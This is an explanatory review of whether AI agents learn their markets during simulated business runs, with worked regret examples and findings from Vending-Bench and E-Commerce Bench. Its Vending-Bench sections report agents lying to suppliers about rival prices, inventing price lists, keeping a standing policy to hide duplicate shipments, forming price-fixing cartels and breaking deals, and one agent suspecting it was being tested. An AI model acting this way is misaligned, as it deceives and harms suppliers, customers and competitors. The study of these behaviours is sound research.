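# Do AI agents learn their market while they run a business? Evidence from simulations and real shops

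## What learning a market during a deployment means, and why profit does not measure it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal someone gave it. Since 2025, researchers have had such agents run whole businesses: simulated vending machines, simulated online stores and a few real shops. The agent finds suppliers, sets prices, answers customers and pays the bills. A deployment, or run, is one continuous period of this work without retraining. Researchers count the money at the end of the run, which can cover a simulated year or several months of real time.

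Profit shows the owner how well the business did, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the agent learned about its market while trading. One agent may start with good prices because its training data contained a lot about retail, then never look at its sales figures. Another may start badly, work out what customers want, and finish with the same balance. The difference matters to anyone who plans to leave an agent in charge for years in a changing market.

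### Learning with fixed weights

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns the text it reads into the text it writes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares two ways an agent can benefit from experience after training, which are keeping the experience in its text and having somebody update its weights. The weights do not change during a business run, so what the agent finds out about its customers can affect its later behaviour only if it is in text the agent can read. A change in behaviour that comes from what a model has read during the run is usually called in-context learning.

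Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) formalize this in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* At step t the agent draws an action a_t from a policy π_θ(· | h_{t−1}), where h_{t−1} is the transcript so far. The environment returns a record x_t, such as a sales report, and both are added to the transcript, so that h_t = (h_{t−1}, a_t, x_t). The parameters θ never change, so the agent can learn only through the way its choices depend on the growing transcript. The agent's own actions determine what evidence it sees next, whereas in a prompt of worked examples someone else has picked the evidence. An agent that never tries a price of $4, for example, never finds out how much it would sell at that price.

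A model can in principle learn while its weights stay fixed. Wu and colleagues proved that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can approximate a broad class of learning procedures this way over a limited number of steps, including standard algorithms for balancing experiment against profit. However, the network in their construction may get deeper as the number of steps grows, and the proof does not show whether a particular commercial model learns.

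In practice, the transcript grows too long for the model's context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it fills up, the harness removes the oldest text, which is called eviction. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, manages its context and stores its notes. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated year of running online stores, gave every model a window of 128,000 tokens. Once the text passed 120,000 tokens, the harness dropped the oldest exchanges until it had freed about 60,000. It did this 1,495 times over 90 runs, and GPT-5.5 lost about 28 windows' worth of history per run. To keep information, the agent can write memory notes, which it saves outside the context window and can read again later. Fan and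 colleagues allowed 20 notes and told the agents exactly how eviction works, so that each agent could choose what to keep.

As a result, the model sees only part of what happened. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses h_t for the complete history and z_t for the part that reaches the agent. The agent can learn only from z_t. If a supplier accepted a low price in February, but eviction removed the conversation and no note mentions it, the agent can't use that information in August.

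Context window size matters even for agents that can write files. *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's set of 134 day-long tasks in software, science and other fields, compares Claude Opus 4.8 with a 200,000-token window to the same model with a million-token window. On 42 tasks, the model scored 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale with the larger window after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

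### From a market signal to a changed price

A market signal is evidence about the market that reaches the agent from customers, competitors or its own sales data. Customers write messages, haggle, return goods or stop coming. Competitors change their prices and stock. The sales data show what the agent sold, when, at what price, and what the goods had cost.

Each source has a weakness. A customer's complaint is explicit, but it comes from one person, who may just want a discount. (If a person also tells the agent that it should change something it does, that is a correction, about the plainest signal an agent can get.) The agent can see a competitor's price but not the reason for it. Sales data are hard to fake, but they arrive late, and several causes can produce the same figure. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a cross-border wholesale shop, includes these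 problems on purpose. Some early reports of market events are false, and the agent has to pay for stock long before it learns whether anyone wants it.

Suppose a shop's daily sales jump from 8 units to 16 in the middle of a run. Four things have to happen before the agent changes its price in response.

To notice the jump, the agent has to compare the sales report with earlier ones. In E-Commerce Bench, the agent starts the day with a news feed, the time and a couple of warnings. It has to make a tool call to get any precise figure, and that takes some minutes of its simulated working day.

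The agent then has to record what it noticed, unless it will make its decision before the report leaves its context window. For example, in *T1* (2026), a project to train agents on long computer tasks, a wrong setting made 98.3% of the full summaries of past work fail, so agents kept only a small part of their history. They repeated work they had already finished, and the average task took 30 turns, up from 22.

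The agent has to retrieve the record when it sets prices, and the record has to still be true. If demand, costs or competition shift during the run, old notes become bad advice. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of this problem, singles out written summaries as risky because they reduce many observations to a rule, and the rule is worded just as confidently after the market has changed.

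Last, the agent has to act on the information it gets. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often settled on a wrong belief early and kept it even as feedback repeatedly showed that their answers were wrong.

If an agent fails at any of these steps, the accounts show the same unchanged price, but the failures need very different fixes. Better notes don't help an agent that never opens the sales report, and a larger context window doesn't help one that reads the report but doesn't act on it.

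### Two shops with the same profit

A hypothetical shop sells one product, which costs it $1 a unit. For the first 100 days, it sells 20 − 4p units a day at a price of p dollars. Demand then rises overnight, and for the next 100 days it sells 28 − 4p units a day.

Daily profit in the first period is (p − 1)(20 − 4p), which is highest at p = $3, where the shop sells 8 units and makes $16. In the second period, daily profit is (p − 1)(28 − 4p), which is highest at p = $4, where the shop sells 12 units and makes $36.

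Agent A charges $3 on all 200 days. Agent B starts too low, charging $2 for 50 days, then charges $3 for 100 days and $4 for the last 50. If B made both changes because of what it saw in its sales data, then B, unlike A, fits the definition of adaptation: a revision of strategy that responds to a market signal and improves results under the conditions at the time.

Regret is the gap between what an agent earned and what the best available choice would have earned at that time. Day by day it looks like this:

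| Days | Best price and daily profit | A: price, daily profit | A: daily regret | B: price, daily profit | B: daily regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | $3, $16 | $3, $16 | $0 | $2, $12 | $4 |
| 51–100 | $3, $16 | $3, $16 | $0 | $3, $16 | $0 |
| 101–150 | $4, $36 | $3, $32 | $4 | $3, $32 | $4 |
| 151–200 | $4, $36 | $3, $32 | $4 | $4, $36 | $0 |
| Whole run | $5,200 | $4,800 | $400 | $4,800 | $400 |

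Both agents finish with $4,800, A by starting at the right price and B by moving to it. On day 200, only B is charging the right price, so it would earn $4 a day more than A if the run continued.

A's failure, if it is one, is that it never tried another price. It would be unfair to call this stupid, because the doubling of its sales at $3 on day 101, from 8 to 16, does not show whether the best price has changed. If the shop had gained a second crowd of identical customers, demand would be 40 − 8p, which also gives 16 sales at $3, and the best price would still be $3. The only way to tell the two markets apart is to test a different price. At $4, the shop sells 12 units if the best price has moved and 8 if it has not.

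### Seven measures and how each can mislead

The final balance is the easiest number to collect, but it is the same for A and B. It also depends on everything else a business needs besides learning. Pan and colleagues say that profit alone cannot explain why an agent succeeds or fails, and Asawa and colleagues make the related point that a generally strong system can score high without learning.

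Profit can rise during a run without any learning. A's profit doubles, from $1,600 in the first half to $3,200 in the second, because customer demand grew. If the same market ran in reverse, with strong demand first, an agent that tracked the best price perfectly would see its daily profit fall from $36 to $16. A profit trend is therefore informative only after subtracting the change the market caused by itself. Even in a fixed environment, a rising curve may not show learning. *EdgeBench* explains that a curve showing the best result so far climbs by luck, because more time means more tries.

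Regret against the best current choice makes that subtraction. Jiang and Zhao (2026), in *On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing*, define it as the revenue a seller loses compared with one who knows the true demand at every moment. Total regret adds nothing here, because it equals $5,200 minus profit and so ranks agents within one market exactly as the balance does. The evidence of learning is in how regret changes over time. B's regret falls to zero twice, the second time 50 days after the shift, while A's rises on day 101 and stays up. Run and Ding therefore recommend reporting the recovery time after a change, along with the whole regret curve.

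Zero regret may be luck, as it was for A's first 100 days. Some regret is also unavoidable while an agent learns. Jiang and Zhao show that when demand jumps between s stable periods, over T customers and with d features to take into account, even the best possible pricing rule has a worst-case regret that grows roughly as √(sdT). Regret should also be measured against a benchmark that changes with the market. The best single price for all 200 days is $3.50, which earns $5,000, so an agent that switched from $3 to $4 at the right moment would earn $200 more and show negative regret against that fixed price. Similarly, in *Low-Rank Bandit Methods for High-Dimensional Dynamic Pricing* (2018), learning algorithms overtake the best fixed prices after sudden shifts in demand. The bigger practical problem is that nobody can compute a real shop's regret exactly, because the true demand is known only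 in a simulation.

Another test, which needs no new runs of the agent, compares its choices with the same choices in a random order. The evaluator shuffles the agent's 200 daily prices across the days many times and calculates what each shuffled run would have earned. Shuffling makes no difference for A, because it charged the same price every day. B's shuffled runs earn $4,400 on average, so the order of its choices added $400, and no other order would have earned more. Fan and colleagues apply the idea to the prices that agents pay when they buy the same item from the same supplier again. The test can't always tell whether an agent has learned. An agent that raises its prices every few months out of habit would also score well in a rising market, and one that never varies its choices gets a neutral score whether it failed to learn or had nothing left to learn.

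One can also compare the agent with something that does not learn. The simplest candidate is a baseline strategy, a fixed program with no language model, but the result depends heavily on which program one picks. A program that always charges $3 is equivalent to agent A, and agent B only matches its result. The strongest program in Business Arena updates its own estimates of demand as it trades, so an agent that loses to it may be worse at learning or at some other part of the job.

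Asawa and colleagues make a closer comparison, between the same system's results on the same tasks with and without its accumulated history. They call the difference gain, and divide it by the room for improvement the system had without its history. If B would have kept charging its opening price of $2 without a memory, it would have earned $3,200. Its gain is then $1,600 out of a possible $2,000, or 80%. A's gain is zero. Their own tests also show that a system with a lower score can have a higher gain. With a notepad for memory, GPT-5.4 had a normalised score of 8.0% and a gain of 7.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a score of 3.5% and a gain of 18.2%. The method suits a series of separate tasks better than a business, because a shopkeeper who loses all memory every morning also forgets which orders are on the way. The resulting losses would be counted as evidence that the version with a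 memory had learned.

A planted shock gives better evidence of cause and effect. The researcher changes the market at a known moment without telling the agent, and also does an otherwise identical run without the change. If B raises its price to $4 in both, it was following a habit. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) did this outside business. Its agents choose among four actions under a hidden rule. Partway through, one factor in the rule is replaced by a different one, and another factor's effect reverses. The researchers score the choices, and separately ask the agent what it thinks the rule is, before the change and at the end. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, scoring 67 for its choices, on a scale where random choice gets 0 and perfect choice 100, and 64 out of 100 for stating what had changed. GPT-6 Sol scored 62 and 48, and GPT-6 Luna 35 and 10.

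The twin runs without a rule change were essential for interpreting these scores. On average the models did 6.2 points better in them. The weakest models gained less than one point, because they had not learned the original rule either and so had nothing to unlearn. GPT-6 Sol also hardly gained, but apparently because it coped well with the change, even though it could not describe it very well. This result is a good reason to score noticing a change, at least in the sense of being able to describe it, separately from acting well.

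Surviving a shock is only limited evidence that an agent has learned its market. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) simulates a finance chief's job over 132 months. Conditions worsen around months 40 to 60, and most agents fail then. Qwen3.5-9B survived with a cash reserve that had peaked at $100.2 million, while most others had stayed near their initial $15 million. Building a large reserve is good management, but the reserve would carry an agent through a downturn even if the agent never noticed it.

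The most direct method is to restart a run from a saved state with one thing changed. For example, an experimenter could save B's run on the evening of day 150, with its transcript, its notes and the state of the market, and make two copies. One copy would continue unchanged. In the other, the experimenter would replace the sales figures since day 101 with the old 8 a day. If that copy still raised its price to $4, the sales data were not the reason. Pan and colleagues built tools for such comparisons into Business Arena. The method needs a simulator, and it needs many continuations of each copy because a language model's output varies from one try to the next. It also tests only one moment in one run, and someone has to choose that moment.

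None of the seven measures is enough alone. For a simulated business, the best combination is probably to track regret before and after a planted shock and use restarts to check the cause. Most of this can't be done in a real shop, where researchers can only examine the record of what the agent read and what it did next.

### Why learning from a short prompt is weak evidence

Learning a market during a deployment is harder than picking up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, which language models do well. In a short prompt everything is visible at once, so the model doesn't have to record or retrieve anything. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains models to learn from their own attempts, but it limits each task to three rounds of a game so that the whole history fits into 32,768 tokens. A run of E-Commerce Bench takes between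 1,000 and 4,000 actions. The examples in a prompt also usually describe one fixed rule, so each further example helps, whereas in a changing market another month of history may describe customers who have since left.

There are signs that a model's ability to learn in context does not extend to histories longer than those it was trained on. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a small model trained on histories of about ten episodes of a navigation task. At episode 10 it earned a return of 0.834, more than a model trained on histories five times as long. By episode 50 its return had fallen to 0.532, while the other model's was 0.980. A commercial language model may well behave differently from this specialised network.

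*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) attributes the decline in language-model agents' performance more to the number of steps that depend on one another than to the length of the text. It covers tasks of 2 to 32 steps, and a shop takes about 32 on a slow morning. Each doubling of the steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. Compressing the history lowered that factor to about 0.50, so cutting the context made the decline steeper.

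The best evidence on the other side comes from *EdgeBench*. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 points in one continuous twelve-hour run and 36.1 when it had six fresh starts of two hours each and only the best result counted. So agents can build on experience for half a day. Part of the 6.9-point difference must come from half-finished work that the continuous agent still had on disk, though, and the tasks were easier to learn from than markets. A judge graded the work on request, the standard stayed the same, and a failed attempt did not lower the score. A shop that tries a bad price loses money and may not find out for weeks.

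## Vending-Bench: a simulated vending machine, alone and among competitors

Vending-Bench is a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine. Andon Labs published it in February 2025, the year before E-Commerce Bench and Business Arena came out, and has since added a harder version and one with competitors. Every version scores the agent by its wealth at the end of the run, so most of the evidence about learning comes from excerpts of the agents' reasoning, notes and e-mails.

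### The 2025 version and its one human player

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and charged it $2 a day for the machine's location. The agent had to find wholesalers, order goods by e-mail, set prices and keep the machine full. A second model stood in for the person who would do the physical work. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee ten days in a row. The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save as many notes as it liked.

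For comparison, one person played for five hours through a chat window, with no more information than the models had, and finished with a net worth of $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, o3-mini $907 and GPT-4o $335. This baseline is weak because the person got through only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini reached 222, and because one run can't show how much people's results vary. Sonnet's results varied between runs, and the worst ended at $476 with no sales.

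The human participant haggled, looked up sales statistics and bought a wide range of goods to find out what sold. In its best run, Sonnet, an early model, tracked each product's average sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends. Backlund and Petersson had programmed this pattern into the simulation, but the human participant never noticed it. In one order e-mail, Sonnet put sales of Red Bull at 6 to 7 units a day, with weekend peaks of 8 to 10.

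Sonnet probably didn't need its notes for this, because it took 51 simulated days on average to fill its context window, so its context could hold several weekends at once. It wrote a long summary of every day into its notes and never read them back, although writing the summaries may have helped it reason. Of the four steps from a signal to a changed price, it noticed and recorded but did not retrieve.

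In the bad runs, agents failed to give up a wrong belief. Typically, a supplier's e-mail named an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed that morning that the goods had come. When it tried to stock the machine, it got an error, because the delivery was due later in the day. Checking again in the evening would have solved the problem. Instead, Claude 3.5 Haiku spent weeks threatening a supplier with legal action over goods that had arrived, and in one run Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another run, Sonnet sold little because it had not understood how to stock the machine. It noticed the poor sales but blamed the location and began looking into permits for a new one.

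A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on its business and produced nothing useful for hundreds of messages, until it noticed that an e-mail was dated later than its failed attempt to stock the machine. It then tried again and made some sales.

### A year in Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 starting balance, the $2 daily fee and the single machine. A run now lasts a simulated year, but ends early if the agent goes more than ten consecutive days without paying the fee. The agent is scored only on its final bank balance, and is told this in its instructions.

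The agent first searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them to ask for prices. They reply overnight. It haggles, places an order and waits for the goods to reach its storage room in San Francisco. Then it moves them into the machine, sets prices, lets the day pass and looks at what sold. It repeats this for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output. That is far more than a context window holds, so Andon Labs added better tools for notes and reminders.

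The suppliers are also harder to deal with. Some quote unreasonable prices or advertise one deal and deliver another, and even the honest ones try to charge as much as they can. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs based these problems on its experience with real vending machines, including those in Project Vend, which it ran with Anthropic.

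The market signals differ in speed and in how easy they are to read:

| Market signal | When the agent gets it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | The next morning | Weekday, season, weather and chance also affect sales, and an empty slot hides demand |
| Cash in the machine | When the agent collects it | Until then the business looks poorer than it is |
| A supplier's quote or refusal | Overnight | Opening quotes are often high, and some suppliers cheat |
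| A late delivery | Days after the order | It may mean a delay, a fraud or a bankruptcy |
| A refund demand | At any time | It comes from one customer |
| A rival's price cut (competitive version only) | By the next morning, through lost sales | A rainy Monday looks much the same |

This feedback is quick for retail. An agent that raises the price of a soda on Monday has the day's sales figure on Tuesday, and after two or three weeks it can compare sales at the old and new prices under similar conditions.

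How much there is to learn about prices depends on the demand model. In the first version, GPT-4o gave every product three fixed numbers: a reference price r, base sales b, and an elasticity e, which sets how strongly sales fall as the price rises. The program then multiplied sales by factors for the weekday, month, weather and variety of goods on offer, added random noise, and capped the result at the stock in the machine. If one assumes that the effect of price is a straight line, and writes m for all the other factors together, expected daily sales at a price p are

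q = b · m · [1 − e(p − r)/r].

For a product that costs the agent c, daily profit is (p − c)q, which is highest at

p* = ½ · [c + r(1 + 1/e)].

The best price does not depend on b or m. With a reference price of $2, an elasticity of 1.5 and a cost of $1, it is about $2.17 on both a wet Monday in February and a sunny Saturday in June. If the agent finds a supplier who charges $0.80, the best price falls by ten cents, to about $2.07.

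If the second version works the same way, a lone agent can use the weekday and the weather to decide how much to stock, but they rarely affect the best price, and only when stock is short. The agent needs to find each product's best price once and then adjust it when its costs change. During the year, it is mainly supply that changes. An agent with a good first guess at prices would lose little by never revising them, so the solo game is a fairly easy test of how well an agent adapts as a seller.

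### What the highest scores have in common

By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest balance listed by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The table below adds selected results for other models from the Andon Labs leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each figure is an average over several runs.

| Model | Average balance after one year, to the nearest $100 |
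|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Small differences on the leaderboard mean little. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, but the margin on Opus 5's result is $2,094 either way.

All of these agents made money, but Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores. Gemini 4 Carbon, the best agent, got 26% of that. The $63,000 is not the result of a person's run, but if it is about right, the best agent's total regret is around $46,500. That total doesn't show how much of the regret comes from failing to learn. An agent might fall short by overpaying for stock all year,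 stocking the wrong goods, or growing too slowly from its first $500.

According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and to buy at good prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers.

An agent is unlikely to learn its market if it stops using its tools, for example to read its email. In the 2025 version, o3-mini had long stretches in which it waited for the next day without restocking or writing to suppliers, and its net worth fell. But steady tool use isn't the same as learning, since an agent could check its sales every morning for a year and never change a price.

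Good sourcing is closer to learning. An agent that collects several quotes, rejects the first and moves its orders to the cheapest supplier has responded to market signals. But a model may already know from its training that wholesalers start with high prices, and so haggle well from day one. Distinguishing learning from prior knowledge would require data on whether the prices an agent pays fall as it gains experience with its suppliers, which a leaderboard of final balances doesn't include.

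According to 新智元, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected it was in a test and recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It still came twelfth. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, haggled weakly, paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods, and had trouble remembering things. Knowing the form of the demand model saves an agent some work, but it still has to find the values for each product.

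Fable 5.2's suspicion may have hurt it more than its knowledge helped. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. The simulation does include planted bankruptcies and refund demands, but a bankrupt supplier won't deliver stock even if the bankruptcy was planted. Andon Labs attributes the low score only partly to the resulting caution.

### Agents that changed their suppliers and their tactics

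The best dated examples of agents revising their conduct come from Andon Labs' September 2026 tests, and most of them are examples of lying.

On day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda after its supplier had refused its request for $1.00. Thirteen steps after paying, it falsely told a competing supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Although dishonest, this fits the definition of adaptation. The agent responded to a refusal by trying another supplier with a different argument, and it got an offer 26% lower. This is also about the easiest kind of adaptation, because it took only a few steps and the agent had everything it needed in its context window.

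A second example, from day 200 of another run, is more impressive. Opus 5.5 sent a new supplier a long list of prices that it claimed its previous distributor had charged. Its reasoning shows how it made them up. It estimated that it had really paid about 1.2 times a benchmark price for each product, and decided to ask for 0.95 times the benchmark, or 79% of the real price. Every price on the list was between 78% and 80% of what it had paid. So the agent could use the prices of a whole range of goods, gathered over about three weeks of trading, to set targets for its next negotiation. The excerpt does not show whether the new supplier accepted, so it is unclear whether this revision succeeded.

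Agents can also use notes to carry a change in behavior forward. After suppliers sent duplicate shipments by mistake, Grok 4.7 wrote a standing policy in its notes to hide such shipments from them. This is a good example of learning, because the model turned particular events into a rule for later use, but the rule is seriously unethical.

But Andon Labs mentions in passing that models misremember prices all the time. The company therefore counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Agents that often get their own past prices wrong will have trouble learning from them, however well they bargain.

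These examples are all about buying. None shows an agent changing a retail price because of its sales figures and earning more afterwards, as in the example of the two hypothetical shops. Andon Labs chose the excerpts to illustrate misconduct, so it may have left out routine price changes.

Agents seem to treat complaints only as a cost, not as information about their market. Opus 5.5 refuses customers refunds, and Grok 4.7 refuses most of them. In a real shop, some of those customers would stop coming. Andon Labs lists the weekday, season, weather and price as factors that affect sales, but doesn't mention the machine's reputation. If reputation doesn't affect sales, an agent that refuses every refund has understood its market correctly, and the simulation can't reward an agent for learning from complaints.

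Researchers could settle much of the question of whether agents learn their market by suddenly doubling the cost of soda in some runs and comparing them with runs without the increase. A simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so twenty runs of each kind would cost about $4,200 with Sol. But as of May 2026, Andon Labs had not published the simulation as code that others can run, according to elizaOS, an open-source project that wrote its own version from the 2025 paper. Outsiders who test a rebuilt version can't be sure that their results hold for the original.

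### Rivals on the same street

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can cooperate and trade with one another, but each is scored individually. Competition makes selling much harder, because the best price for a can of soda depends on the prices at nearby machines, which can change every day.

Agents communicate by e-mail and can send each other goods and money. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 round, agents knew their rivals were AI agents, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. Andon Labs' short description of the Arena doesn't explain whether an agent can look up a rival's prices directly. This matters because an agent that can't see a rival's price cut has to work out from its own falling sales that a rival is the cause before it can respond to the cut.

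The July round matched GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Once they learned they would be competing on a busy street, they started to coordinate prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), reports that all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out within days at a profit. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

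By charging $2.14 instead of $2.15, Sol earned 64 cents per bottle rather than 65, in exchange for a chance to take customers from two rivals who had just promised not to go lower. If the rivals match the cut, all three earn a cent less per bottle and have the same incentive to undercut again, so a price war can in principle continue until the price is barely above the $1.50 that each bottle costs them.

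Sol's move was clever, but it wasn't necessarily a response to anything. Sol undercut the agreement as soon as it was made, which suggests that it planned to from the start, or at least didn't wait for evidence of how the others would behave. A better test of adaptation is whether Opus 5 and Kimi K3 then noticed the missing sales, cut their own prices, and trusted Sol's next proposal less.

Sol finished the round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times gives $11,182 for Opus 5, but that is its average when playing alone. Alone, Opus 5 had been ahead of Sol by about $1,600. A single round can't show whether Sol was better at responding to rivals.

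Four later games give a steadier picture, and competition made every model poorer in them:

| Model | Alone | Arena, average of four games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four. Opus 5.5 lost the smallest share of its income. It may have handled its rivals well, or it may have had less to lose because it was already earning less than it could have. The balances don't show which.

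Price agreements have been common in the Arena since at least Claude Opus 4.6, which formed a cartel with its competitors, as Futurism reported. How often they happen depends strongly on the model. Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than its predecessors, and that it earned less. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start any collusion when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs in other simulations. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

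This pattern looks more like a disposition than learning. If Opus 5 had worked out in each game whether a cartel would be profitable against those particular rivals, it would probably have decided against one now and then. When an agent colludes in all six games, or in none, the decision probably comes from its training.

Fable 5 came nearer to building a strategy on a rival's situation. It planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier so that it could dictate his prices, and wrote in its reasoning of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The plan required the agent to recognize that the competitor needed goods and to sell drinks to a rival as well as to the public. But Andon Labs describes this as a plan, which doesn't count as adaptation until it has improved results.

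### Suppliers played by a language model

The score depends heavily on buying at low prices, so it matters how the simulated suppliers negotiate. In the 2025 version, a wholesaler answered only if its e-mail address existed in the real world, and GPT-4o wrote the reply using facts about the company from a web search. A chat model trained to be agreeable may accept terms that no real wholesaler would. A real salesperson has a price list and a margin to protect, and can ask to see a competitor's invoice. When Opus 5.5 invented a competing price of $1.00 for soda and a supplier promptly matched it, the agent may have found a weakness in the language model playing the supplier.

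Andon Labs has partly addressed this by making the suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 tougher, and the results suggest that they don't give in to everyone. Fable 5.2 paid 40% too much, which would be unlikely if every supplier lowered its price at the first request. Agents can get good prices without lying, since GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs reports never lied, has the second-highest balance in the table. Real salespeople also sometimes match a quote they haven't checked.

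The worry about realism also matters less for measuring learning than for measuring profit. Even an unrealistic market can test whether an agent learns, as long as it has rules that the agent doesn't know at the start and can discover. An agent that finds out in March which arguments work on its suppliers, and uses them in April, has learned something, even if those arguments would fail with a human wholesaler. Its dollar balance, however, would be a poor guide to what it could earn in a real shop.

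Suppliers who give in easily weaken the test, because an agent has no reason to find out that one supplier checks claims and another holds a grudge if its first bluff usually works. Andon Labs' list of troubles includes suppliers who cheat the agent, but not suppliers who catch the agent cheating.

In the 2025 version, GPT-4o also made up the numbers that determine what the simulated customers buy: each product's reference price, base sales and elasticity. Demand for a Snickers bar therefore depends on one language model's guess about what people will pay for it. Another model trained on much of the same text may well make the same guess, and so set nearly the right price on the first day without having learned anything from a customer.

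## E-Commerce Bench: does an agent pay less the second time?

A buyer who orders the same item from the same supplier several times learns what price that supplier will accept. An agent that learns during a run should use that knowledge, so repeat purchases offer the most direct measurement of learning so far. Fan and colleagues, most of whom work in Alibaba's Qwen team, included this measurement in E-Commerce Bench, published in August 2026. Most of the 18 models they tested tended to pay more on later orders than on earlier ones.

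### A year on a simulated marketplace

The agent starts with ¥100,000 on January 1 and trades for 365 simulated days on a Chinese online marketplace. The products and suppliers come from data on Taobao and Tmall, Alibaba's shopping sites. The agent can run up to four stores at once, each of a different type, such as fashion or pet supplies. Under its instructions, only its final balance counts.

The agent gets all its stock by writing to suppliers and haggling. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 cheat. The agent is told that some are dishonest, but not which ones. A message takes 30 minutes of a ten-hour working day whether it goes to one supplier or ten, so comparing quotes takes little extra time.

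Cash is tight at first. The agent pays for stock immediately, but only gets a customer's money nine days after shipping the order, and has to withdraw it from the platform. In one example, buying 40 accessories costs ¥2,447 and brings in the first cash on day 16. The run ends if the bank account is overdrawn for ten consecutive days. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17 in two of its five runs, before receiving any revenue.

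A year of trading fills the 128,000-token context window many times over, so the agent should use one of its 20 memory notes to save any price it will need later.

### Bargaining by formula

In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers, so a low price may mean only that the agent persuaded the model. In E-Commerce Bench, a program sets every price, and a small language model only puts the decision into words. The agent therefore can't talk a supplier below its floor, the lowest price that supplier will accept.

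Each item has a public reference price, which is roughly what shops charge for it, and a hidden floor. For an honest supplier, neither changes all year. The opening quote is on average halfway between them. A supplier called Ridge Express, for example, sells a packet of pills with a reference price of ¥199.75 and a floor of ¥101.27, and its opening quote averages about ¥150. When it makes a counter-offer, it moves part of the way to its floor:

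next quote = last quote − λ · (last quote − floor) + noise.

The fraction λ is larger for a supplier that is keen to sell, and smaller if the agent has been raising its own offers quickly. Within one negotiation the quote never goes up. If the agent offers at least the floor, the supplier accepts in round k with probability

σ(6δ + u − 2(1 − √(k/10)) + ρs + ξg).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. δ is the offer minus the floor, divided by 1.5 times the usual opening quote, and u is the supplier's urgency. The last two terms depend on the agent's recent behavior. s is how fast it has been raising its offers, and g is 1 if its latest raise was small. The supplier's temperament sets ρ and ξ. Since ρ is never positive, a history of quick concessions can lower the chance of a deal but never increase it.

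Under these rules, a good price stays useful. If a supplier accepted ¥103 in February, its floor is at most ¥103, so it can accept ¥103 again in August. The supplier never walks away from an offer at or above its floor, so the agent can open with its old best price and keep repeating it, risking only lost time. The formula implies that, for the most common type of honest supplier, an offer just above the floor succeeds within four rounds about nine times in ten.

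Daily demand for an item also follows a formula, a base rate multiplied by factors for price, weekend, promotion, season, events in the news and the store's reputation. Two capacity limits then reduce that demand, and the agent can't sell more than it has in stock. The few random numbers come from a seed that all runs share, so two runs with identical actions end with exactly the same amount of money.

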